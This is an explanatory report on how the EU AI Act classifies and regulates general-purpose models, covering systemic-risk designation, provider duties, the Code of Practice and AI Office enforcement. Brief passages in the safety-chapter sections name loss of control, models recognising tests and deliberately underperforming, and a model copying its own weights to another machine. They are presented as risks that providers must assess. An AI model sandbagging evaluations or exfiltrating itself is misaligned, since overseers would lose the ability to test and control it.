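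The best reply is that this argument would make almost any large model general-purpose. A weather model can forecast rain, wind and storms for farmers, airlines and insurers. If breadth within a field were enough, the word "general-purpose" would exclude only models with a single narrow use. The European Commission avoids this problem by relying mainly on language, which can deal with almost any subject. ESM3 accepts keywords for a protein's function, but this falls far short of being able to discuss a protein.

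ESM3's critics can point to Annex XIII, which names "biological sequences" as a type of input and output, but this does not make a model limited to such sequences general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues take the wording as a sign that legislators had biological risks in mind, which is probably right. However, a large language model can also read and write protein sequences, and the criterion makes sense as a reason to look more closely at that model. Recital 110 mentions lower barriers to weapons development, but it too describes risks from general-purpose models and does not extend the definition to other models.

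The Guidelines leave the Commission a little room because they make an exception for general models that don't meet the indicative criterion. Their example excluding models of "physical systems" also applies only if the model is narrow. The Commission could therefore cover a specialised model without contradicting the Guidelines, although Qureshi and colleagues see no clear way for it to do so.

ESM3 is probably not that exception. Article 3(63) does not rule out specialised models, but all of ESM3's tasks concern the same kind of molecule, and "significant generality" has to mean more than versatility within a speciality. A model that could also plan experiments and interpret scientific papers would be a much more plausible exception, but it would almost certainly need language to do so, and with enough compute it would meet the ordinary criterion anyway.

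### Applying Annex XIII to ESM3

If the Commission accepted ESM3 as general-purpose, designation would be easier to argue for. Qureshi and colleagues rely on point (d), since the model handles biological sequences, and on published work that presents it as a leading model for protein design. Point (d) also refers to the state of the art "for each modality", which suggests comparing ESM3 with other protein models rather than with chatbots on law or programming.

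The other criteria give less support for designation. The largest version's parameter count and compute are substantial but well below those of the leading language models, and the paper doesn't report the number of business or end users. The Commission would therefore have to base its decision mainly on what ESM3 can do in biology, and the existing evidence for that consists of the subjective ratings.

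Designation would also come late for the open version. The provider would have to assess and reduce the risks, and Qureshi and colleagues describe restricting access as a typical measure, but people who have already downloaded the weights would keep them. The duties could reduce risk more effectively for the next protein model if the Commission designated it before release.

Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies, which the EU could combine:

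- The Commission could read "generality" broadly and designate ESM3 under the existing law.
- It could revise the Guidelines to drop the language requirement or add a test for generality within a field.
- Legislators could amend Article 51 so that the Commission can designate a model that is not general-purpose.
- The EU could use other laws, such as its export controls on goods with civilian and military uses or the proposed Biotech Act.

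Qureshi and colleagues consider designation the easiest short-term remedy and would prefer to combine it with new Guidelines. Both depend on the same contestable reading of Article 3(63), and the Guidelines would not bind the Court. An amendment would take longer, but it would solve the problem, which is that the Act makes generality a condition for regulating risks that don't depend on it. An amendment would also cover other biological models in the same position, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that export controls would leave a gap inside the EU.

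### Wide use without leading capability

Unlike ESM3, a chatbot with many users may be clearly general-purpose yet well behind the leading models. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) examines whether such a model could be classified as posing systemic risk. The report was written for the Joint Research Centre but does not represent the Commission's position.

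The paper's main concern is bias. A chatbot influences what its users read and how subjects are framed for them. If a model tended to argue against regulating AI whenever someone asked about it, the effect on one person might be trivial, but across millions of people it could shift public opinion. The paper gives similar examples involving gender stereotypes, American cultural norms and misleading answers about climate change.

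None of this requires a leading model. Röttger and colleagues argue that any reasonably capable language model can be biased, and that the harm comes from ordinary use. They think these risks are probably less severe than those from dangerous capabilities, because reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, but that the harm is almost certainly occurring already. The report explains how the harm could happen but does not measure it in any particular model, so their confidence rests mainly on how widely people use chatbots.

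The paper defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot, but not someone who only reads an AI-written article. Counting indirect exposure would include nearly every internet user in the reach of every major model.

Under their proposal, each company that gives people access to a model would report three monthly figures, restricted to the EU:

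- registered users who sent more than N requests through an app or website;
- unique internet addresses that did so without registering;
- users who sent more than N requests through an API.

N should be above one, to leave out people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users. Counting only API customers would give too low a figure, because a single customer may run an app with a million users. The company behind that app would also report its own users. This would count some people twice, but that should make little difference. The enforcement authority would then add up the figures for each model across all the companies offering it.

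Röttger and colleagues reject easier measures such as download counts, news coverage and surveys. Downloads do not show how many people use a model, and most survey respondents know the product's name but not which version of the model is behind it.

The report suggests that companies might have to report once they have thousands of users, and that a model's reach might count towards systemic risk only once it has millions of users. These figures are expectations, because nobody has the data needed to set the thresholds. The report also leaves open whether the Act allows the Commission to demand monthly figures. This gap is serious for open models, because the companies hosting them are often not their providers under the Act.

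The proposed measure and the figure in Annex XIII can give very different results. A model available to 10,000 businesses with 200 employees each could have two million users or almost none. A companion app with five million users and no business customers would not trigger the presumption in point (f), though the Commission could still consider its users under point (g).

### Whether reach can be enough

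Article 51(1)(b) refers to capabilities "or an impact", and Recital 111 likewise treats significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. If the Commission always had to find leading capabilities, the words "or an impact" would be redundant. Reading impact as a separate ground would let the Commission designate a mediocre model because tens of millions of people use it.

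The definition of systemic risk weighs against designating a model for reach alone, because it covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities and treats reach as one way for those risks to affect the market. Political bias in an average chatbot is hard to describe as specific to high-impact capabilities, because the chatbot lacks them. The extra duties also concern systemic risks as the Act defines them, so a provider designated for reach alone could argue that it has no such risks to assess.

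A designation would be easiest to defend if the Commission used reach to decide a borderline case, such as a model that has 50 million users but is slightly less capable than the leading models. The Commission could designate a model for reach alone under the wording of Article 51, but the provider would have a good argument against it in court.

This unsettled point affects how far the upper class is a capability threshold. If reach can be enough for designation, two equally capable models can have different legal statuses because one is more widely used, and a model can become eligible to leave the class when its users move to a competitor. The class would not be a simple compliance category either, because a provider cannot calculate its status from seven unweighted criteria. Membership below 10^25 FLOP would depend on the Commission's judgement of a model's importance, with capability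 as one factor.

### No known designations

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any designation under the AI Act. It mentions none in its account of the enforcement powers that took effect in August, and it describes technical discussions with providers as its "first tool of choice". There is therefore no decision showing how it would weigh benchmark results against user numbers, or whether it would consider a specialised model at all.

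In August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, rather than under the AI Act. The designation, announced in the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, brings duties for the service. OpenAI reported about 159.1 million average monthly recipients for ChatGPT search, according to Southern (2026) in *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. That figure counts users of a system, whereas a designation under Annex XIII would concern a particular model. It does not show how many of those people used any one of the models behind the service.

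## What providers must do, and what the Code of Practice asks

The Act sets out a provider's main duties in Article 53, for all general-purpose models, and Article 55, for systemic-risk models.

### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

Article 53, in the European Commission's online edition, gives every provider four main tasks:

- Keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation results, for the AI Office and national authorities to request.
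- Give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act.
- Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect opt-outs.
- Publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

Article 54 also requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, the public summary is partly meant to help authors and other rightsholders enforce their rights. None of these tasks grows with the model's ability, so the provider of a modest chatbot has the same list as the provider of a model just below the upper class.

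artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out four more duties for systemic-risk models. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, which includes attacking it to find weaknesses. It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including risks from the model's development. It must report serious incidents "without undue delay", and it must protect both the model and the hardware that holds it against intruders.

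Article 55 does not specify which tests to run, how much risk is acceptable or how many days of delay are undue. The Code of Practice covers tests and delays in some detail, but leaves most of the decision about acceptable risk to the provider.

### The open-source exemption

Providers that release a model as open source do not have to prepare either set of documentation or appoint an EU representative. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary. The European Commission reasons that an open release lets people inspect a model but doesn't necessarily reveal what its developer trained it on.

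The exemption depends first on the licence, which must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. A research-only licence does not qualify, nor does one that requires companies with many users to obtain separate permission. The provider may ask for credit, or require people to share modified versions on the same terms. The Guidelines also allow proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights. This is hard to reconcile with another paragraph, which allows no restrictions on use beyond credit and sharing terms.

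The provider must not make money from access to the model either. The Commission also counts indirect methods, such as charging businesses while academics use the model free, or hosting the model only on a website that shows advertisements. Collecting users' personal data counts too, unless the provider needs it solely for the model's security. Optional paid support and premium versions with extra features do not count, as long as the free model remains fully usable.

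Finally, the provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, including its capabilities and limitations.

Two companies could therefore release identical copies of a 7-billion-parameter model and have different duties solely because of their licences. If one uses a permissive licence and the other requires firms with more than ten million users to pay, only the second has to prepare the technical documentation. The legislators justify this on the grounds that an open release already provides much of the transparency that the documentation is for.

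The open-source exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models. An open-source provider whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP therefore takes on more new duties than a closed competitor would. Both become subject to Article 55, but the open-source provider must also start producing the documentation it was previously exempt from.

### What signing the Code achieves

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). On 1 August 2025, three weeks after its publication, the Commission and the board of member states' representatives assessed the Code as adequate. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* lists twelve commitments, of which one concerns transparency, one copyright,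 and ten safety and security.

The assessment confirms that providers can use the Code to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55, but the Code does not give them the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. A provider that follows the Code has a good answer when the AI Office asks how it complies, but the Commission could still find it in breach of the Act. According to the Code's own objectives, adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

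If a provider shows compliance by means other than the Code, the European Commission expects it to explain its measures, for instance in a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's. The provider can also expect more requests for information. A provider can sign only some chapters, but it loses the benefit of signing for the chapters it leaves out. When the Commission sets a fine, it may take into account the commitments a provider has carried out and reduce the amount.

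### The documentation form

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) combines the two sets of documentation in one form. A signatory must have the information ready when it releases the model, keep it up to date and store old versions for ten years after release. The signatory gives companies that build on the model their share of the information without waiting for a request. Authorities must ask for theirs, state a legal basis and request only what they strictly need.

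The form gives different recipients different levels of detail:

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Types and sources of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
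| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Energy used in training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reasons for key design choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware needed to run the model | No | No | Yes |

Downstream modifiers need to know the original model's training compute to apply the one-third rule, but the information the form gives them includes neither that figure nor the amount of training data, from which they could have estimated it. A company that builds on the model can request further information that it needs to comply with the Act. The signatory should normally answer within 14 days, but can still protect its trade secrets. If it withholds the compute figure for that reason, the modifier may have to use the lower fallback threshold.

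The form has no field for test results, even though Article 53 includes evaluation results in the technical documentation. For a model without systemic risk, the AI Office would learn from a complete form how many parameters the model has and how much energy its training took, but not how well it performs any task. This omission is strange because the Act defines general-purpose models by their competence at many tasks. The AI Office can ask for additional information, but it would first have to recognize that it needed it.

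### Copyright

Under a 2019 EU directive, developers may copy works to extract patterns from them if they have lawful access and the rightsholder has not opted out. The Copyright chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, asks signatories to write and carry out a policy for respecting these limits. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* calls this "a fairly loose requirement". That seems a little harsh, because the policy has to incorporate the chapter's other measures, some of which are quite specific.

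When signatories collect training data with crawlers (programs that visit and copy web pages), they must not bypass paywalls. They must also avoid websites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistently infringing copyright on a commercial scale.

Opt-outs caused more disagreement. Signatories must obey robots.txt, a file that lists the pages a website does not want crawled. The European Parliament's research service notes that using it for copyright is controversial because it wasn't designed for that purpose (EPRS, 2025). Each website sets its own file, so a photographer whose pictures appear on a newspaper's site cannot use that file to opt out. An opt-out stored in the image file would stay with the picture when it appeared on other sites.

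The chair of the drafting group argued that the Code could firmly require compliance only with robots.txt, because no other international standard existed. For other methods, the chair argued, it could ask for "best efforts". COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, opposed this view, as did rightsholders. The final text also commits signatories to other machine-readable methods, but only if a standards body has adopted them, or if they are technically workable, widely used and generally agreed in talks at EU level. The Commission began consulting on which methods should qualify in December 2025, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025).

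These commitments cover crawlers that a signatory runs or has others run on its behalf. If the signatory uses a dataset that a third party has already scraped, ordinary copyright law still applies, but the crawling measures do not.

Signatories must also use proportionate technical safeguards to stop their models from unlawfully reproducing protected training content. They ban infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, warn users against such uses in the documentation. They must give rightsholders a contact and a way to complain, and act on complaints within a reasonable time. Following the chapter does not protect a provider from copyright claims, because courts decide such claims under other laws.

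### A safety framework before there is a finished model

The third chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), sets out ten commitments and is only for providers of systemic-risk models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects leading developers to test and secure their models.

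Suppose the developer from the notification example, which plans a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, has signed the Code. It notifies the Commission on 16 November 2026, trains its language model from 1 December to the end of February 2027, and hopes to offer the model through an API from 1 June.

Commitment 1 requires a Safety and Security Framework, a document describing how the developer will assess and reduce systemic risks. The developer must approve it within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release. In this case the first deadline applies, so the framework is due on 14 December, two weeks into training. The developer must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within another five business days.

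In the framework, the developer explains how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable and what protections it will add as the model becomes more capable. The developer also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution.

The developer must also name trigger points in the framework for quick, often automated, tests throughout the model's life. It might test after every 10^25 FLOP of training and whenever it gives the model a new tool. Reaching a given amount of compute here prompts a test of the model's abilities, whereas under Article 51 it takes the place of one.

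Developers that have never written such a document can start from the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) by METR, a research group that tests AI models. The example draws mainly on this chapter. Signatories must review their frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think a framework is no longer adequate.

### Identifying the risks

Under Commitment 2, the developer must always assess four risks:

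- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.** The model could make attacks or accidents easier or more destructive.
- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model could enable large, sophisticated attacks, for instance by finding security holes automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

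A provider must consider all four of these risks, even if it thinks some are unlikely. It identifies other risks by listing possible harms to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chapter's examples include harm to mental health, discrimination, environmental damage and concentration of power. The provider then considers what could cause each harm, such as the model's abilities, tendencies, access to tools or number of users.

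A risk on this longer list counts as systemic only if it meets the Act's definition, which requires it to be specific to high-impact capabilities. For example, the developer might worry that users will become dependent on companion apps it expects other companies to build on its model. It could leave this risk out if it concluded that older models create the same risk. A different developer might keep the risk in because it thinks its model is much more engaging than older ones. The chapter asks signatories to resolve doubtful cases in good faith, considering how likely and how severe the harm is.

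The developer writes scenarios for each risk it identifies. One might describe a person without laboratory training who uses the model to plan how to produce a pathogen.

### Testing what the model can do

Commitment 3 covers the analysis of each risk. The developer collects outside information, tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a word such as "moderate" instead of a number, if the method behind it is state of the art.

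For the pathogen scenario, the developer could begin with biology questions and then run a human uplift study, which compares how people perform with and without the model. The study would measure how much the model helps a person, which the questions alone can't do. If, hypothetically, 20% of novices completed a set of harmless but similar planning tasks using only the internet, and 35% did so with the model, the uplift would be 15 percentage points.

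A low score is useful only if the testers tried hard enough, so the chapter requires strong "elicitation", which means bringing out the most a model can do. Testers must at least match what a relevant attacker could manage, which may involve fine-tuning the model, giving it tools or letting it compute for longer. They should also guard against the model recognising a test and deliberately underperforming. Where appropriate, they get a version with the fewest safeguards, so that refusals aren't mistaken for inability. Under the chapter, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

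Independent outside evaluators must also test the model. A signatory can go without them if it has searched properly and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its decision. It can also go without them if the model is no riskier than one it already knows well.

By the time of the full evaluation in the spring, the developer's model has been in the systemic-risk class for months because of its training compute. A low score would not remove the model from that class, though it could reduce the developer's obligations.

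Article 51 compares a model with the most advanced models, whereas these tests examine whether it could contribute to particular harms. A model could be less capable than the most advanced models at most tasks and still give an attacker dangerous help with one.

### Risk tiers and the decision to release

Commitment 4 comes closest to a capability threshold. For each of the four compulsory risks, the developer must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. For other risks, the developer may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The developer may release the model or continue developing it only if it judges the risks acceptable.

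The developer might define its cyber tiers by the share of 200 realistic attack tasks that a model completes. At 50%, a model enters the second tier, and only vetted users may use its strongest cyber functions. At 80%, it enters the third tier, and the developer does not release it until protections improve.

The new model completes 44% of the tasks. But the developer has to include a safety margin, partly because its testers may have missed some of the model's ability. With a margin of 8 percentage points, the result could be as high as 52%, so the developer applies the second tier's restrictions.

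Another signatory could set its second tier at 70% on the same 200 tasks. With the same margin, an identical model would stay in the first tier, and every customer would get it without those restrictions. Both scales are measurable, concern capability and include a tier that the model has not reached. The chapter gives no percentage, benchmark or level of harm that would show which company had set the right threshold.

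### Who should set the tiers

One objection is that this arrangement lets companies set the decisive thresholds that are supposed to restrain them. A company that sets a low threshold may have to delay a product while its competitors sell theirs. When it revises its tiers, it also knows roughly how its next model will perform, so it could set the threshold just above that level.

IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that Brando Benifei, Axel Voss and other members of the European Parliament criticised the final text for its weaker provisions on assessing and reducing risk and its last-minute cuts to public transparency. They also objected that most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft while Parliament had not been consulted on the changes.

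The main reply is that fixed thresholds would soon be outdated. Samwald and colleagues argue for interpreting the chapter by its purpose because AI develops rapidly and the text has to remain "future-proof". A benchmark that separates dangerous models from safe ones this year may be too easy next year, and if the list of tests were fixed, developers would know exactly what to train for. Companies also know things about their unreleased models that people writing a code could not know.

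This is a good argument against putting numbers in the Code, but a weaker one for letting companies choose them, since the AI Office could publish a common set of tiers and revise it every six months. A better defence of the present arrangement is that officials would need an agreed test for each risk before they could set common tiers, and requiring companies to publish or submit their attempts may be a reasonable way to develop those tests.

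The provider must still justify its tiers to the AI Office, show how they keep risk acceptable, and use methods that are at least state of the art, which the chapter defines as going beyond accepted best practice. If two companies submit very different thresholds for the same ability, officials can ask why. Such comparisons might gradually produce a common standard, but only if the AI Office has the staff and the willingness to challenge a company's judgement.

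### Protecting the model and its users

Commitment 5 requires safety mitigations that can withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. The developer could filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor its inputs and outputs, or give access to a small group first. The choice has to suit the method of release, because a filter on an API is of little use once anyone can download the weights and run the model without it.

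Commitment 6 covers theft, and under it the developer must set a Security Goal that names the attackers it intends to keep out, including insiders and outside groups without state backing. The chapter describes such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and good attack infrastructure, but no existing access to the company. Insiders can include AI models, such as one that tries to copy its own weights to another machine.

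Most of the required measures are familiar from corporate security. The developer keeps a register of every copy of the weights, encrypts them, limits access to them and checks the background of staff who have access. It may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The commitment stops applying when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

### Lighter duties for weaker models

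A weak model stays in the systemic-risk class, but its provider may have less to do under the Code. The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A thief would have little reason to steal the less capable model. The exemption becomes easier to meet as open models improve, so a provider can be freed from the commitment because other models have overtaken its own. The Act's compute presumption does not adjust for improvements in other models.

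The chapter has a second, narrower form of relief for a "similarly safe or safer model". The developer compares its new model with a reference model that either has completed the full risk process or was on the market before July 2025. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must not foresee any new way for it to cause harm. The developer doesn't need outside evaluators for any risk where the new model qualifies, and if it qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly update of its report.

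Established companies benefit most from this rule. They can compare a new model with one of their own, while a newcomer would need a competitor's parameters and the other information required for a full assessment. A newcomer might therefore do more work to release its first model than a leading company does to release a cheaper version of last year's model, even if the newcomer's model is weaker.

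### Reporting to the AI Office

Commitment 7 requires a Model Report by the day of release, which is 1 June 2027 in the example. The report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. It contains all the evaluation results that matter for systemic risk, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It also includes any available reports from outside evaluators and describes how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months.

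If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim report first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The chapter does not require the AI Office's approval for release, so the developer makes that decision and gives the Office its reasons.

The developer must update the report if something materially undermines the report's reasoning, such as new training, new tools or more computation when the model answers. Many of these changes add no training compute. If the developer plans the change itself, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version. It must also update the report every six months while the model is among the developer's most capable, unless an exception applies.

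The public sees much less, because Commitment 10 asks signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. Companies can remove commercially sensitive details, so outsiders may be unable to compare tiers across companies.

### Responsibility inside the company

Commitment 8 concerns who inside the company answers for systemic risk. It distinguishes four responsibilities:

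- overseeing how the company manages risk
- managing the risks directly
- supporting and monitoring that work
- checking that it is adequate

A provider could give oversight of systemic risks to a board committee and responsibility for managing them to its head of research. For support and monitoring, the Code's Safety and Security chapter recommends an executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development. An internal audit team could provide assurance. A provider that follows this structure, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to have met this part of the Code. Smaller companies can use a simpler arrangement.

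The commitment also requires providers to give the people responsible enough staff, money and computing power, and to maintain a workplace where employees can raise concerns. Under the commitment, one sign of such a workplace is that the provider does not retaliate against staff who inform the authorities about systemic risks.

On 28 October 2026, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of how to interpret these rules. It concentrates on the allocation of the four responsibilities, where it finds the greatest need for clarification. It examines the wording, context and purpose of the rules, compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a detailed checklist. The need for such a study 15 months after the Code was published suggests that even the Code's more procedural parts leave signatories a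 good deal to interpret.

### Deadlines after an incident

Commitment 9 replaces Article 55's "without undue delay" with numbers:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
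| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights protections | 15 days |

These deadlines also apply when the model was involved indirectly, or when the provider has reasonable grounds to suspect that its model was a cause. They run from the day the provider learns of the model's involvement. If attackers disabled a power station on 3 August and the provider discovered on 10 August that they had used its model, the first report would be due on 12 August.

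A provider could delay the deadline by not looking for a connection. To prevent this, the chapter requires signatories to check sources such as police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and to make it easier for users and other companies to report problems. After the first report, the provider sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

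### Who signed and who refused

In August 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories to the whole Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as smaller developers such as Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Pleias. Signing all three chapters does not show that a company has a systemic-risk model, because providers without one can also sign the safety chapter.

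xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. The Commission's list gives no reason for its choice.

Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced this on 18 July 2025, objecting that the Code creates "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contains measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). DeepSeek was also missing from the Commission's list, though absence from a voluntary list is not a public refusal.

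Kaplan has a point about the detail, since Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators, a separate risk executive or a two-day deadline for incidents. But a code that only repeated the article would not help providers comply with it, and a provider that thinks the Code's measures go too far can propose different ones. Voss and his colleagues made nearly the opposite complaint in their letter. They agreed that the Code creates legal uncertainty, but argued that it narrows the Act.

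Refusing to sign the Code does not remove any of the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Meta avoids formally committing to the Code's tiers and deadlines, but if it places a new systemic-risk model on the EU market, officials could still ask why its methods differ from the Code's.

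## How the AI Office supervises providers

Only the Commission can enforce Chapter V. Under Article 88, it does so through the AI Office, wherever the provider has its headquarters. EU privacy law divides similar work among 27 national authorities. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) says this division has slowed enforcement.

Since its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, the AI Office no longer has to depend on providers' cooperation.

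### The powers and their order

| Article | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | When it needs them to assess compliance |
| 92 | Test a model | When documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate the risks of a systemic-risk model |
| 93 | Require compliance with Articles 53 and 54 | When necessary and appropriate |
| 93 | Require measures against a systemic risk | After a test has raised serious concern about that risk |
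| 93 | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | When necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | Fine the provider | After finding an intentional or negligent breach |

The Commission doesn't have to work down this list in order, but it usually will, because it uses what it learns at one step as evidence for the next. It could fine a provider for poor risk assessment under Article 55 based on documents alone, but it would have to test the model before ordering better safeguards. Article 93 does not require a test before the Commission orders withdrawal or recall, although these are much harsher measures.

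The AI Office prefers to start with technical talks, which WSGR says may intensify now that the office has formal powers. If a provider offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle cases this way.

The AI Office also needs ways to detect problems. Article 89 allows it to monitor providers, and companies that build on a model can complain about the model's provider. The European Commission has opened a channel for these complaints and a separate tool for whistleblowers. Anyone can use the Commission's general complaint tool, but only to report providers of AI systems.

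### Testing a model

Article 92 lets the Commission test general-purpose models on two grounds. It can check whether any such model complies with the Act if the provider's documents leave compliance unclear. It can also investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, but only for systemic-risk models.

If a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP turned out to be unusually good at hacking, the Commission could ask the provider for existing test results. But it could not run its own tests for that risk until it had established that the model belonged in the systemic-risk class, even though those tests would be the best evidence that it belonged there.

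Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, a provider may have to give access to a model's weights, its source code and the servers that run it. This access can go beyond what the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, presumably in part to stop it from using the test questions to prepare its next model.

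Outside experts can run the tests on the Commission's behalf. To judge their independence, the Commission considers whether they have had a contract with any provider in at least the previous twelve months. The rule is sensible, but it may exclude some of the best candidates. Christoph describes the pool of people qualified to test frontier models as thin, and the most obvious clients for these people are the developers.

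The Commission's own team is small. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in late July, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had earlier told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office employed more than 140 people. Over 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The figures of 36 and over 40 may describe the same unit at different times. Christoph cites a Pour Demain report that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

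The Commission does not appear to have announced any test under Article 92. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has been testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had offered the agency access to its Mythos model before the Commission could demand it, so at least part of this testing seems to have begun voluntarily.

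### Fines and urgent measures

A fine can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover below €500 million could therefore be fined more than 3% of its turnover. Christoph puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

The same maximum applies to a provider that gives misleading answers or refuses access to its model. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for failures to provide information or access, but this looks like a mistake. Those figures appear in Article 99, which covers misleading information given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify AI systems.

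Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider can see the Commission's file only after receiving those findings. The Commission must impose any fine within five years of the conduct or, if the conduct is ongoing, within five years of the day it ends. This period restarts whenever the Commission takes a step in its investigation.

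The Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market before opening a case if it makes a preliminary finding of a breach and there is an urgent risk of serious harm.

### The AI Omnibus

The AI Omnibus left the duties of model providers and their enforcement date unchanged. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the Omnibus is Regulation 2026/1744 and applies from 27 July.

The AI Office now also enforces the Act's rules for AI systems built on a model from the same provider, and for systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The same officials therefore supervise both ChatGPT and the OpenAI models behind it. This should help them supervise AI agents, whose behaviour depends on the tools and permissions around the model as well as on the model itself. But it also gives a small office more work.

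### What signing the Code changes

The Commission has the same powers over signatories and non-signatories and can impose the same maximum fine on both, but it checks their compliance differently. According to the Guidelines, it will place more trust in signatories, while other providers can expect more requests and more detailed questions.

Christoph argued in May 2026 that this difference would encourage companies to sign only if the AI Office made it visible. The first round of requests did not make it very visible. Officials seem to have chosen recipients mainly based on whether they were already talking to the AI Office, which a company can do without signing.

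### The first formal requests

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* supports this date. In an interview published on 26 August, Virkkunen told the outlet that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week.

More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. According to Mätzler, the requests show that the AI Office expects providers to have checked which class their models belong to, prepared their documentation and appointed an EU representative if they need one.

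The Commission also asked providers of systemic-risk models about their duties under Article 55. Virkkunen told Euractiv that it wanted to know how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Some leading developers did not receive a request because they had already been in close contact with the Commission.

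The simple request that Mätzler describes is the milder form of request. If a company doesn't answer it, the Commission can send a second one, and the company then risks a fine if it still doesn't answer.

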